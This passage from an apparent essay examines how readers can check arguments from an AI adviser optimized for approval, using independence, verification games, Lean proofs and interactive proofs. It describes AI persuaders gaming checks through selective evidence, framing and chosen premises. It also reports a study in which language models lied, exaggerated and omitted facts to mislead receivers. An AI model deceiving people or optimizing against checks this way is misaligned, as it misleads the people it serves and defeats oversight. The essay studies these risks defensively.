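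People may use facts *about* their own reasoning, as long as they don't assume it was correct. For example, suppose a person checks a simple sum several times with pencil and calculator and gets 17, but a friend who seemed to be doing the same says the answer is 13. This almost never happens unless one of them is joking, careless or unwell, and the first person knows that they are none of these. They can therefore stay confident in their answer, for a reason that doesn't depend on which numbers they were adding.

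Christensen tests this distinction with two versions of an exam. A student is taking a multiple-choice math test that sometimes includes decoys, which are wrong answers that seem right at first. On a question about dice, C seems right to the student, who then decides C counts the 2 twice and switches to A. A friend who is equally good at these tests chooses C.

Staying with A seems reasonable for the student. Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving, who devised this version of the case, think it shows that Independence is false, because the natural reason for dismissing the friend's answer is mathematical, namely that C counts the 2 twice. Christensen offers another reason. When one person seems to have spotted a decoy and the other has chosen it, the first is usually right. The student could have said this before seeing the question.

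Christensen then makes the test trickier by adding an equal number of questions with "double decoys", correct answers that look like decoys. The student and the friend have often disagreed in this way, and each has been right equally often. The dice question goes as before, but now the student can't dismiss the friend's answer. The mathematical reason is just as available as it was in the original version, and only the track record has changed, so the mathematical reason can't have been what made the dismissal reasonable there.

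An adviser trained on approval may produce something like the extra tricky test. Arguments for surprising conclusions often explain the mistake behind the usual view, and a reader who follows the explanation feels that they have seen through a decoy. How reliable that feeling is depends on how often arguments from this kind of source have been correct when they produced it.

Christensen uses the same distinction to explain why rechecking one's own steps helps. Someone who repeats a calculation in the same way gets no new mathematical reason for the answer. But they learn that they got the same result twice, which is evidence that they were right the first time.

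How much rechecking helps depends on the kind of mistake. It is good at catching slips of attention, but it does little for another of Christensen's characters, a pilot who is flying a small plane so high that lack of oxygen has probably impaired her judgment, though she feels clear-headed. She has to work out from her gauges whether she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, and whatever distorts her first calculation is likely to distort a second. Rereading the adviser's argument has the same weakness if training has fitted the argument to the reader's habits. If 99% of the true conclusions and 98% of the false ones that survived one reading would also survive another, surviving the second reading would raise the reader's credence from 10.5% to 10.6%.

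### Is the independence principle needed?

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, accepts that people are often dogmatic when they reason that a claim is true and that any expert who denies it must therefore be mistaken. But he argues that the ordinary requirement to consider all of one's evidence is enough to explain why, without a separate requirement of independence. Once the expert's opinion is part of the evidence, the total evidence may no longer support the claim, and the person would then have no basis for dismissing the expert.

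Christensen replies that this leaves the hardest part unexplained, because sometimes the original evidence guarantees that the claim is true. He compares two math tests. In one, the examiner has assigned the right answers to the letters A to E at random, so before reading question 8, a student thinks answer C, which is 15, has a 20% chance of being right. The student then reads the question, 2.5 × (9 − 3), and becomes almost certain that C is right. In the other test, a student gets 15 for the same problem, then learns that they have taken a drug that makes people get such problems wrong four times in five without noticing. This student's confidence should drop to about 20%.

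Both students have statistical evidence that points to 20%, and both have a problem whose correct answer is certainly 15. Yet the arithmetic outweighs the statistics for only one of them. Christensen argues that the other student, having learned about the drug, can't rely fully on the arithmetic, because Independence rules that out. He therefore thinks Independence may be part of what it means to take all of one's evidence into account.

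Kelly also offers a possible counterexample, in which someone who knows the historical evidence for the Holocaust meets a denier who is ignorant of much of it. Kelly thinks this person can dismiss the denier by appealing to what the evidence shows. Christensen thinks they need only the fact that they have learned from good sources and the denier has not. Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, finds this bizarre, since anyone who may mention having more evidence should also be free to cite it. Christensen answers with two weather forecasters who have the same data and equally good records but disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow. Neither can dismiss the other just by citing the data, even if one of them has read it correctly, so citing the evidence is not enough by itself.

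Christensen's replies are persuasive, but he admits that he has no precise version of the principle and that finding one may be the principle's biggest problem. This matters less for the adviser's reader because, on Kelly's view too, what the reader knows about the adviser's training is part of their total evidence. That knowledge can leave the conclusion poorly supported however good the argument looks.

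How much of their own thinking a person should set aside depends on what may have gone wrong with it. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor named Freny uses a blood test to rule out one disease by simple reasoning and another by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that disrupts only complicated statistical thinking. She can still trust her judgment about the first disease, although both judgments rest on the same blood test. Similarly, a check needs to be independent of the particular fault that the reader has reason to suspect. A calculator is a good check on a tired person's arithmetic, but not on whether they are adding up the right numbers.

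### How a persuader can contaminate a check

A persuader can weaken a check without tampering with the person or program that carries it out, for example by choosing what gets checked. Suppose the argument about the migraine drug has 20 steps and the pharmacologist has time to examine five. Suppose also that arguments for true conclusions have no faulty steps, and arguments for false ones have exactly one, which she would recognize if she examined it. If the adviser picks the five steps, it can always avoid the faulty one, so her approval gives the reader no evidence. If she picks them at random, she has a 25% chance of finding any fault, so her approval would raise the reader's credence only from 10.5% to about 13.5%.

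The persuader can also frame the question. A pharmacologist asked to point out mistakes in the adviser's summary will tend to check the claims in it. If the reader instead asks her how the drug compares with other ways of preventing migraines, she has to form her own view and may notice something the summary left out.

Framing and selection are more powerful when the persuader knows its audience. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) describes firms and political campaigns that use what they have learned about individual consumers and voters to decide what to disclose to them. Those consumers and voters can benefit too, since some of what they hear is more relevant to them. But an adviser that remembers a reader's past conversations would also know which omissions that reader is unlikely to notice.

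If the persuader supplies the evidence, even a diligent checker can reach the wrong conclusion. The adviser might send the pharmacologist six published trials that all found that the drug works. She could confirm that it described each one correctly and still not know about ten others that found no effect. Her check would establish that the adviser had reported its sources accurately, but not whether the drug works.

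The checker may still share the flaw that let the argument fool the reader. If the reader missed a shift in the meaning of a key word, a friend may well miss it too. Another AI system that the same developer trained on the same judgments may be no better. Suppose a friend approves 90% of arguments for true conclusions and normally only 5% of arguments for false ones, but approves 60% of the arguments for false conclusions that fooled the reader. The friend's approval then raises the probability that the conclusion is true to only about 15%, the same as if the persuader had optimized against the check.

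Readers can avoid much of the persuader's influence on a check by deciding how to check a claim before they read the argument, choosing at random which steps to check, and having the checker find the evidence. Keeping the check secret also helps. If a developer rewards the next version of an AI adviser for passing a check, the check becomes a training target, as human approval did, and passing it becomes weaker evidence that a claim is true. For some kinds of claims, computer scientists have designed checks that keep the chance of passing a false claim below a stated bound, whatever the persuader does.

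### What a missing check signals

If a persuader could easily have proved a claim but didn't, that is a reason to doubt the claim. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this reasoning for sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but don't have to. In the market that Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyzes, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about a product is unfavorable to it.

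Suppose that restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 to 5, with equal numbers at each grade, and that any restaurant can display its official grade for free. If none did, customers would assume an average grade of 3, so restaurants with a 4 or 5 would gain by displaying theirs. The average among the rest would then be 2, so restaurants with a 3 would gain by displaying theirs, and then those with a 2. Only restaurants with a 1 have nothing to gain, so customers can correctly assume that any restaurant that doesn't display its grade has a 1. Economists call this process unraveling.

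Real audiences are more trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple version of this game in a laboratory. A sender saw a number and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing, and a receiver then guessed it. Senders earned more for high guesses, and receivers earned more for accurate ones. Although participants played 45 rounds with changing partners and took both roles, senders stayed silent more often than the theory predicts, and many receivers guessed far above the average number that silent senders were hiding. Receivers guessed better if they learned the true number after every round, or if the researchers told them how often senders had revealed each number.

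Most persuaders can prove some of what they claim but not all of it. In *Verification Required* (February 2026), Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein studied this situation with five language models, which took turns as sender and receiver. The sender got a private list of 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, then wrote a message with an incentive to make some of the facts look better than they were. The receiver had to estimate every fact on the list. Claims about half of the facts could be verified, but the receiver could check only a few and lost points for each check. The sender lost points if the receiver caught it lying about a fact that could be verified with certainty.

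The researchers then varied the rules for one pair of models. When the receiver could verify nothing and the sender could make claims for free, lies and exaggerations increased sharply. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, lies largely disappeared, but the sender left out more and mentioned mostly favorable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule and least accurate with no verification. As verification got weaker, the receiver also became more likely to reject true claims.

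The length of the list also mattered. With 12 facts, Kimi K2 Thinking was the best sender and did well by lying and exaggerating aggressively. With 24 facts, receivers caught its lies more often, and Grok 4.1 Fast overtook it. Grok's omissions, weighted by importance, rose from about 8% of the short list to 50% of the long one.

Mahmud and colleagues also found that models that were good at persuading tended to be poor at judging other models' messages, and vice versa. An AI system's skill at making arguments is therefore a weak reason to trust it to check them. But receivers could improve. When the researchers told Grok which kinds of facts the most successful receivers had verified, and how much they had spent on verification, Grok cut its own verification costs by up to 18.7% without becoming less accurate.

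When an adviser's conclusion lacks a certificate, such as a registered trial with a positive result, how far the reader's credence should fall depends on how often a true conclusion of this kind would have come with one. Suppose false conclusions never get a certificate. If the adviser would have supplied one for 80% of true conclusions, its absence should lower the reader's credence from 10.5% to about 2%, but only to 10% if the adviser would have supplied one for 5% of them. A missing certificate is therefore almost no evidence against the conclusion when nobody knows how to certify a true answer to the question.

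The reader should also consider why the adviser offered no certificate. According to *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, unraveling stops working when an audience is unsure whether the speaker knows the facts. The adviser might not know that a trial exists, or it might know and not mention it because the people who judged its answers in training never cared about certificates. The reader can settle some of this by asking for one. If a certificate would be easy to get and the adviser responds with more argument instead, the reader should become more doubtful of the conclusion, however good the argument is.

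## What can formal verification of an argument's steps establish?

The most demanding certificate an adviser could supply for an argument is a proof that a computer can check. Mathematicians and engineers write such proofs with programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Isabelle. Once a computer has checked the proof, a reader no longer needs to judge whether each step follows from the ones before it, but still needs to judge the assumptions and whether the conclusion means what it appears to mean.

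### How a proof assistant works

Take the theorem that adding two even numbers gives an even number. To prove it in Lean, an author does roughly the following:

1. State the theorem in Lean's formal language, using a definition of "even". A number is even if it equals 2 × k for some whole number k.
2. Supply a proof. If the two numbers are 2 × j and 2 × k, their sum is 2 × (j + k), by a law of arithmetic that someone has already proved in Lean.
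3. Run the proof through the kernel, a small program that checks every inference against the rules of Lean's logic.

If the author had mistakenly written 2 × (j + k + 1), the kernel would have rejected the proof regardless of any explanation the author gave.

Few authors spell out every inference, relying instead on tactics, which are programs that search for the missing details. According to Lean's reference manual, every tactic has to produce a full proof for the kernel to check, so a faulty tactic can't get a bad proof accepted. The same goes for an AI system that writes proofs, because the kernel receives only the proof, with no information about who wrote it or why.

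Formal verification removes the reader's reason to discount the steps. Once the argument is written in Lean, the reader's confidence in the steps rests on a check by Lean's kernel, which nobody trained on approval. The proof also uses the same definition of a key word throughout, so an argument that needs the word to change meaning will fail.

A working Lean kernel rejects every invalid proof, so a persuader can't get one accepted by trying repeatedly, as it could with an imperfect check. Submitting a million drafts only gives it a million chances to find a valid proof. A failed check is less informative than a pass, because a basically sound argument may still skip steps or use concepts that nobody has yet defined in Lean.

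### Three results from 2026

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, though a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Anyone can calculate the determinant, then confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place and so can't be reversed.

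Computer checks of the counterexample followed at once. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies it in Isabelle and is dated the day of the announcement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of 7,559 formal problem statements that began at Google DeepMind, also has a proof in Lean. The collection already contained a statement of the conjecture, so nobody could have worded it to suit the counterexample.

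Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, says a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, a reviewer's question two months into checking it exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has about 13 million lines, and people wrote only one line of the Lean, the statement of the theorem.

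An invalid step can survive in a written argument if every reviewer accepts it, but the kernel rejects it. Before trying to prove a statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma (an intermediate theorem) because it thought a certain map could be cancelled from both sides of an equation. After another agent objected, the first found that the cancellation was invalid and the lemma false. Even if no agent had objected, the kernel would have rejected any attempt to prove the lemma.

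Kevin Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. He said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof of the theorem but a great deal about formalization, The Next Web reports in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already believed the theorem, so the new proof hardly changed how confident anyone should be in it. But it showed that when an argument is far too long for a person to check, we can still find out whether its steps are valid without having to trust its author.

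The third case is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof runs to some 15,000 pages, by Scientific American's count, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Tanswell and Berg report in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that even mathematicians who worked on the proof believed it contained many errors, but thought experts could easily fix them all. The company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026). The company reported that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, wrote this version in 24 days, and that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

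On that account, the theorem is true but parts of the published proof were wrong, so the formal check covers only the corrected proof. Something similar could happen with the adviser's argument, because Scientific American notes that the AI systems that translate proofs into Lean can also detect and correct minor errors. A reader who learns that a translated argument has passed should ask what changed in translation. If the translator replaced the central step, the conclusion may be proved even though the explanation that impressed the reader is wrong.

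### Is a computer's verdict enough?

Tanswell and Berg argue that a proof generated by a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, even if a computer checks it. They build on a debate about the Four Color Theorem, whose 1970s proof relied on a computer to work through a huge number of cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen the whole proof, so people had to accept part of it on empirical evidence that a machine had run correctly. Other philosophers replied that a long proof on paper also depends on the empirical assumption that its human authors calculated correctly. Buzzard answers such worries by saying that "you can choose your level of paranoia". Anyone who doubts the result can run the check again on a different machine.

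This objection matters less to someone deciding how confident to be in a theorem. Tanswell and Berg accept that a person can be very well justified in believing a theorem without mathematical justification, such as when an expert has vouched for it. A successful check by the kernel can provide at least that much justification, even if it gives the reader no understanding of why the theorem is true.

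They also argue that nobody can be sure a language model has settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians, and this concern does carry over. A mismatch wouldn't affect whether a step is valid, since the kernel applies the same rules regardless, but it could matter a great deal if the model writes the definitions.

### What the reader still has to trust

Lean's official guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit weaknesses in Lean. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The same rule makes sense for arguments optimized to persuade, because a system rewarded for passing a check may find a loophole even if nobody intended it to.

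The kernel could have a bug. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, to pass. The usual protection is a second kernel written by someone else. Anthropic checked the Fermat proof with nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language, which accepted all of it. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another checker, written in Lean itself, which made it possible to prove parts of the kernel correct. Programs written separately are less likely to share a bug, although they would all inherit any flaw in Lean's logic.

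Axioms are the statements a proof assumes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, such as the principle that one can pick an element from any nonempty collection. An author can add others, and a bad axiom can make anything provable. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives an example. The security company was using an AI model to review code when it found that Lean's two ways of extracting part of a text could disagree. For one extreme request, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole original. Together they implied that an empty text was not empty. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a few lines were enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean displayed its usual check marks.

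The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. A careful reader would also have noticed it, but only if they knew to check the axioms behind the theorem. A single command lists these for any theorem, and here the list included an extra one that made Lean trust the compiled program.

Definitions need checking too. If a file defined "even" to mean "equal to itself", Lean would accept a proof that all numbers are even. But a reader only has to check the definitions that the final statement depends on. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses restricted versions of many advanced concepts, but the theorem itself mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. If Claude had defined one of the advanced concepts strangely, the proof might have failed, but it could not have proved a weaker theorem.

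The theorem's statement also needs checking. For high-risk cases, Lean's guide recommends a tool called comparator. Someone the reader trusts writes the theorem in a separate file, and the tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. According to the guide, people must still trust, among other things, that the file contains no mistakes and that the theorem isn't worded misleadingly. No program can check that alone, because the intended meaning exists only in people's heads and in ordinary language.

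### Proving the wrong statement

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for number 124 on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem had been open for about 30 years. It asks, roughly, whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of certain given numbers, with no power used twice.

Buzzard first responded that someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, explained the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) began. Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which came from two fairly obscure 1997 collections, and its proof appeared to contribute nothing to the harder version in the original 1996 paper. The solution was short and about as difficult as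 a competition problem, and Bloom doubted that anyone had thought seriously about that version before. He speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the question.

The proof was correct and nobody had cheated, but a person who heard that a computer had verified a solution to a 30-year-old Erdős problem would probably have been wrong about which problem it was. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its formal statement also contained an unintended extra assumption, which Aristotle's proof did not need.

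Such mismatches are common. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 that have been corrected, sorted by origin. In some, the formal version mistranslates a clear sentence. In others, the original leaves out a detail that experts take for granted, or is itself wrong. A check of a fixed set of 100 statements found at least 14 that didn't match their sources: seven differed in minor ways, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The project also runs AI provers on the whole collection, and when one settles a problem, it is usually because the statement was wrong.

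These figures come from a project in which human experts review every statement. An adviser that writes its own statements could do much worse. Suppose it considers 1,000 surprising conclusions, of which 100 are true, and finds valid formal proofs for 50 of the true ones. It can't prove any of the 900 false ones, but some of their formal versions are weak enough to prove.

| False conclusions with a provable formal version | How many pass | Credence after a checked proof |
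|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | about 3 | 95% |
| 3% | 27 | 65% |
| 20% | 180 | 22% |

The kernel makes no mistakes in any of these cases, which differ only in how well the formal statements capture the conclusions. The reader therefore gains most when someone independent writes the statement before the adviser starts on the proof. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it announced that AI agents had shown that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Its Lean proof used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes. The announcement was controversial, but Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

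### Gödel's God and Gewirth's rights

Philosophers can use proof assistants too. The logician Kurt Gödel left notes, dated 1970, for a proof that God exists. It starts from axioms about "positive" properties and defines God as a being that has all of them. In 2013, the computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo formalized a version of this argument by the logician Dana Scott, and automated provers confirmed that the conclusion follows from Scott's axioms. They also tried Gödel's original axioms, and a prover called LEO-II found that these contradict one another. In a 2016 paper, they explained how:

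1. Gödel called a property an essence of a thing if it entails every property the thing has. Unlike Scott, he didn't add that the thing must have the essence itself.
2. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself, so this property trivially entails every other. By Gödel's definition, it is an essence of everything.
3. Gödel defined a thing as necessarily existing if something must have each of its essences. For any such thing, there would have to be something different from itself, which is impossible. So nothing could necessarily exist.
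4. But according to his axioms, necessary existence is a positive property, and it follows from them that something could have any given positive property. So something could necessarily exist, which contradicts step 3.

Gödel's original axioms for his argument that God exists are inconsistent. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof assistant would accept a proof from them that God exists and another that God does not. Checking that the steps are valid therefore gives no support to a conclusion if the premises can't all be true. The kernel, the part of a proof assistant that checks the steps, doesn't test for that. Other programs can help by searching for a contradiction, or for a simple model in which all the premises hold. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo used such a program to show that Scott's version of the axioms is consistent.

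The axioms are consistent, but they may still be false. They imply that everything true is necessarily true, so nobody could have eaten a different breakfast from the one they did. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed this out in 1987, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo confirmed it by computer. Many people would take this consequence as a reason to reject at least one of the axioms. Formal verification helps the critic as much as the persuader here, because it shows what else a person who accepts the premises must accept.

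Benzmüller later worked with David Fuenmayor on a moral argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. In 1978, Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves unless they accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. In outline, he reasoned that an agent considers their purpose good. Freedom and well-being are necessary for achieving any purpose, so the agent must consider them necessary goods and therefore claim a right to them. The only basis for this claim is that they are an agent, so they must grant every other agent the same right.

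In 2018, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller published a version of this argument verified in Isabelle. They had to choose a logic for reasoning about obligation, define a right as, roughly, a duty on others not to interfere, and write down assumptions that Gewirth had left implicit. One of these links what is necessarily good for an agent to what *ought* to be the case. Critics have long attacked this part of the argument. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, denied that needing something gives a person a right to it, so he could accept that the conclusion follows from the assumptions and still reject this one.

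The formalization is still useful because it shows a critic exactly where to object. But Isabelle's acceptance is weak evidence for Gewirth's conclusion, since anyone can make an argument valid by adding enough premises. In the extreme case, they can add the premise "if everything so far is true, then so is the conclusion".

### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

Some moral arguments are already mathematical. The economist John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that many people regard as one of the best arguments for utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. It concerns a planner who must choose between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes may depend on chance. One common version has three premises:

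1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. A utility function Uᵢ can then represent them, so that person i prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected Uᵢ.
2. The planner's preferences satisfy the same axioms, so a function W represents them.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the planner prefers the first.

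It follows that there are positive weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant c such that:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + c

In outline, the proof uses the third premise to show that the planner's valuation of a lottery can depend only on how much expected utility it gives each person. The other two premises imply that each person, and the planner, values a coin toss between two lotteries at the average of their values for the two. The planner's valuation must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant, because only functions of that form always preserve averages in this way.

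A proof assistant could check every detail and certify that *if* the three premises hold, *then* the planner's preferences follow a weighted sum of utilities. A person who dislikes the conclusion can still reject a premise. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and the planner is indifferent about which one gets it. The second premise then requires the planner to be indifferent between giving it to one patient outright and tossing a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer, so the planner's preferences need not satisfy all the axioms.

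The theorem may also not match the claim it is used to support, as with the Erdős problem. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that Harsanyi's utilities represent how people rank lotteries, whereas utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go. If someone's willingness to gamble is a poor measure of their welfare, the theorem is true but isn't about utilitarianism. The theorem also leaves open how much weight each person's utility gets, so treating everyone equally requires a further assumption and a way to compare utility between people. A reader who hears only that someone has proved utilitarianism from three plausible premises won't learn about these problems.

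### Impossibility proofs written by AI

Other theorems in ethics show that a set of attractive principles can't all be true. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that any ranking of populations by welfare that satisfies three reasonable conditions has at least one of three unwelcome implications. The best known is the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a large population of very happy people. Another is that it can be better to add people with terrible lives than people with good ones. The third is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare. The proof establishes that people must give up at least one of the principles, but not which one.

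Because the logic of such proofs can be checked, AI may be useful in this part of moral philosophy without being trusted. In April 2026, a blogger who generally expects AI to be comparatively poor at philosophy tested this by asking three sessions of Claude for new impossibility proofs. The first proof concluded that uncertainty about which moral theory is right does not avoid Arrhenius's result. The second concluded that theories that value both total welfare and lessening individuals' worst complaints must either rank options inconsistently or reduce to a single scale. The third gave five reasonable principles for an AI agent's behavior and showed that no agent could satisfy them all.

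The blogger checked the proofs only quickly and found no errors. But the first proof seemed fairly obvious, and the second result followed entirely from the definition of "complaint". The third was a trivial special case of a theorem that Sen had published in 1970.

A harsher commenter pointed out that Arrhenius's theorem obviously applies to a ranking reached by weighing several theories, because it applies to any complete and consistent ranking of populations. The first proof also introduced an axiom about agreement that it never used. Claude almost admitted this, then insisted that the axiom mattered, then admitted that the result held without it. The second proof's formal axioms contained the abbreviation "e.g.", and one of its conditions, that two populations differ by no more than some fixed amount, is true of any two populations.

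Three quick attempts are weak evidence of what AI systems can do, and newer models are much better at mathematics. But the complaints do show what formal verification can and can't catch. In Lean, Claude would have had to replace "e.g." with a definition, and Lean can flag an assumption that a proof never uses. Lean's kernel would still have accepted a proof whose result was trivial or already built into a definition. Nearly everything the blogger and the commenter disliked was in the premises and definitions, and noticing it took knowledge of the subject.

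### The persuader chooses the premises

Suppose that the adviser's surprising conclusion is a moral one, and that it offers a formal proof from five premises, each of which seems 95% likely to the reader. Valid reasoning can't create doubt that wasn't in the premises, so the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that the premises are false. Here that sum is 25%, which means the reader should be at least 75% confident in the conclusion. The guarantee weakens quickly with more premises or less certain ones:

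| Premises | Credence in each | Minimum credence in the conclusion | Chance that all are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 85% | 86% |
| 5 | 95% | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| 10 | 80% | 0% | 11% |

But the reader began with 10% credence in the conclusion, which is inconsistent with giving each of the five premises 95%. The proof doesn't determine whether they should accept the conclusion or become more doubtful of the premises.

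The adviser may have searched through hundreds of possible sets of premises for one that this reader would find obvious, and reworded each premise until it seemed harmless. If so, the feeling that a premise is obvious is the same kind of evidence as the feeling that an argument is convincing, and should be discounted just as much. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because authors have to start from axioms and definitions that others chose long before, and mathematicians can usually agree on a definition when one is missing. There is no comparable set of agreed definitions for words like "right", "fair" and "good", and moral premises are themselves hard to check.

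Suppose the adviser can find valid proofs for 95% of true moral conclusions and 90% of false ones, always from premises that seem obvious to this reader. A kernel has checked every step and made no mistakes. The proof should raise the reader's confidence in its conclusion from 10% to 10.5%, exactly as much as the original argument should have.

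## Can weaker reasoners whom we trust check or rederive the argument?

Few arguments outside mathematics can be translated into Lean, so the reader will usually need a person or an AI model to check them. The checker will often be a weaker reasoner than the adviser, but the reader may still have more reason to trust it. For example, a doctor gains nothing by impressing the reader, and researchers may understand an older AI model's mistakes well.

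Suppose again that the adviser argues that an old, cheap drug prevents migraines. A doctor could check the adviser's steps, looking up the studies it cites and asking whether each claim follows from the ones before. Or she could try rederivation, starting from the question of what prevents migraines and working out her own answer. Checking is usually easier, but the adviser has chosen what she looks at. Rederivation avoids most of that influence, but she may miss a true conclusion that is too hard for her to reach.

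### How a weak verifier can test an unlimited prover

In the 1980s, computer scientists began to study how someone with little computing power could check the claims of someone with an unlimited amount. In an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim. A verifier asks questions about it, some chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects it.

Suppose a color-blind reader has two pencils that look exactly alike to them. The adviser, looking through a camera, says that one is red and the other green. The reader can test this as follows:

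1. Show the adviser both pencils, one in each hand.
2. Put them behind their back and toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the pencils.
3. Show them again and ask whether they have changed places.

If the pencils are different colors, the adviser can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, it can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 right answers, the reader can be confident that the pencils differ, despite still being unable to see the difference.

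This test has the two properties that define an interactive proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that a false claim passes less often than a stated bound, whatever strategy the prover uses. Here the bound is one in a million. Because the adviser can't see the coin, neither intelligence nor training on approval can help it beat that bound.

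A soundness bound, unlike the error rate of an ordinary check, applies to every false claim, including the one the persuader most wants to defend. The reader can therefore rely on it without knowing how the persuader chose its argument.

According to the classic theorem IP = PSPACE, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem's verifier is a program that never makes a mistake, and the problem has to be mathematically precise.

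### What if the checker makes mistakes?

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory to human verifiers, who get tired and make errors. In its main example, a language model produces a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organizer lists everything that would have to be true, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round, the organizer picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If any check fails, the organizer rejects the schedule.

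Suppose the schedule violates one of 20 requirements. Each random check has a 95% chance of missing the violation, so the chance that 60 checks all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The model can't raise that chance, because it controls neither the random choices nor the records.

With a list this short, the organizer would do better to check all 20 requirements once. Random checks save work when the list is long and a false claim would violate many of its requirements. If 10% of the requirements fail, 29 random checks bring the chance of missing every failure below 5%, whether the list has a hundred entries or a million. If only 1% fail, it takes about 300 checks.

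Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about such reviews:

- **Soundness:** If the claim is false, the probability that the human ever accepts it is at most a level chosen in advance, whatever the model does.
- **Completeness:** If the claim is true, the probability that the human accepts it is at least the product, over all the rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that the human carries out the check correctly.

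To get the first guarantee, the organizer keeps a score that starts at 1. Let q be the highest chance that a correctly performed check would pass a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the human performs the check correctly. Each time the claim passes a check, the organizer multiplies the score by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)). The organizer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chosen limit on the chance of false acceptance, so a 5% limit requires a score of 20.

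Both theorems require a value of c that holds whatever the model says, including when it words its answers to confuse the human. Soundness also requires a justified value of q, but not an honest model. Completeness requires an honest model and enough rounds for the score to reach the threshold.

Each added round of checking makes it harder for a bad schedule to pass, but also gives the organizer another chance to reject a good one by mistake. If the organizer performs each check correctly 99% of the time, a schedule must still pass 60 rounds to limit the chance of accepting a bad one to 5%. Even if the model always answers adequately, the completeness theorem then guarantees only that a good schedule will pass with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. A pass would still have a likelihood ratio of at least 11, enough to raise the reader's credence in a claim from 10% to about 55%.

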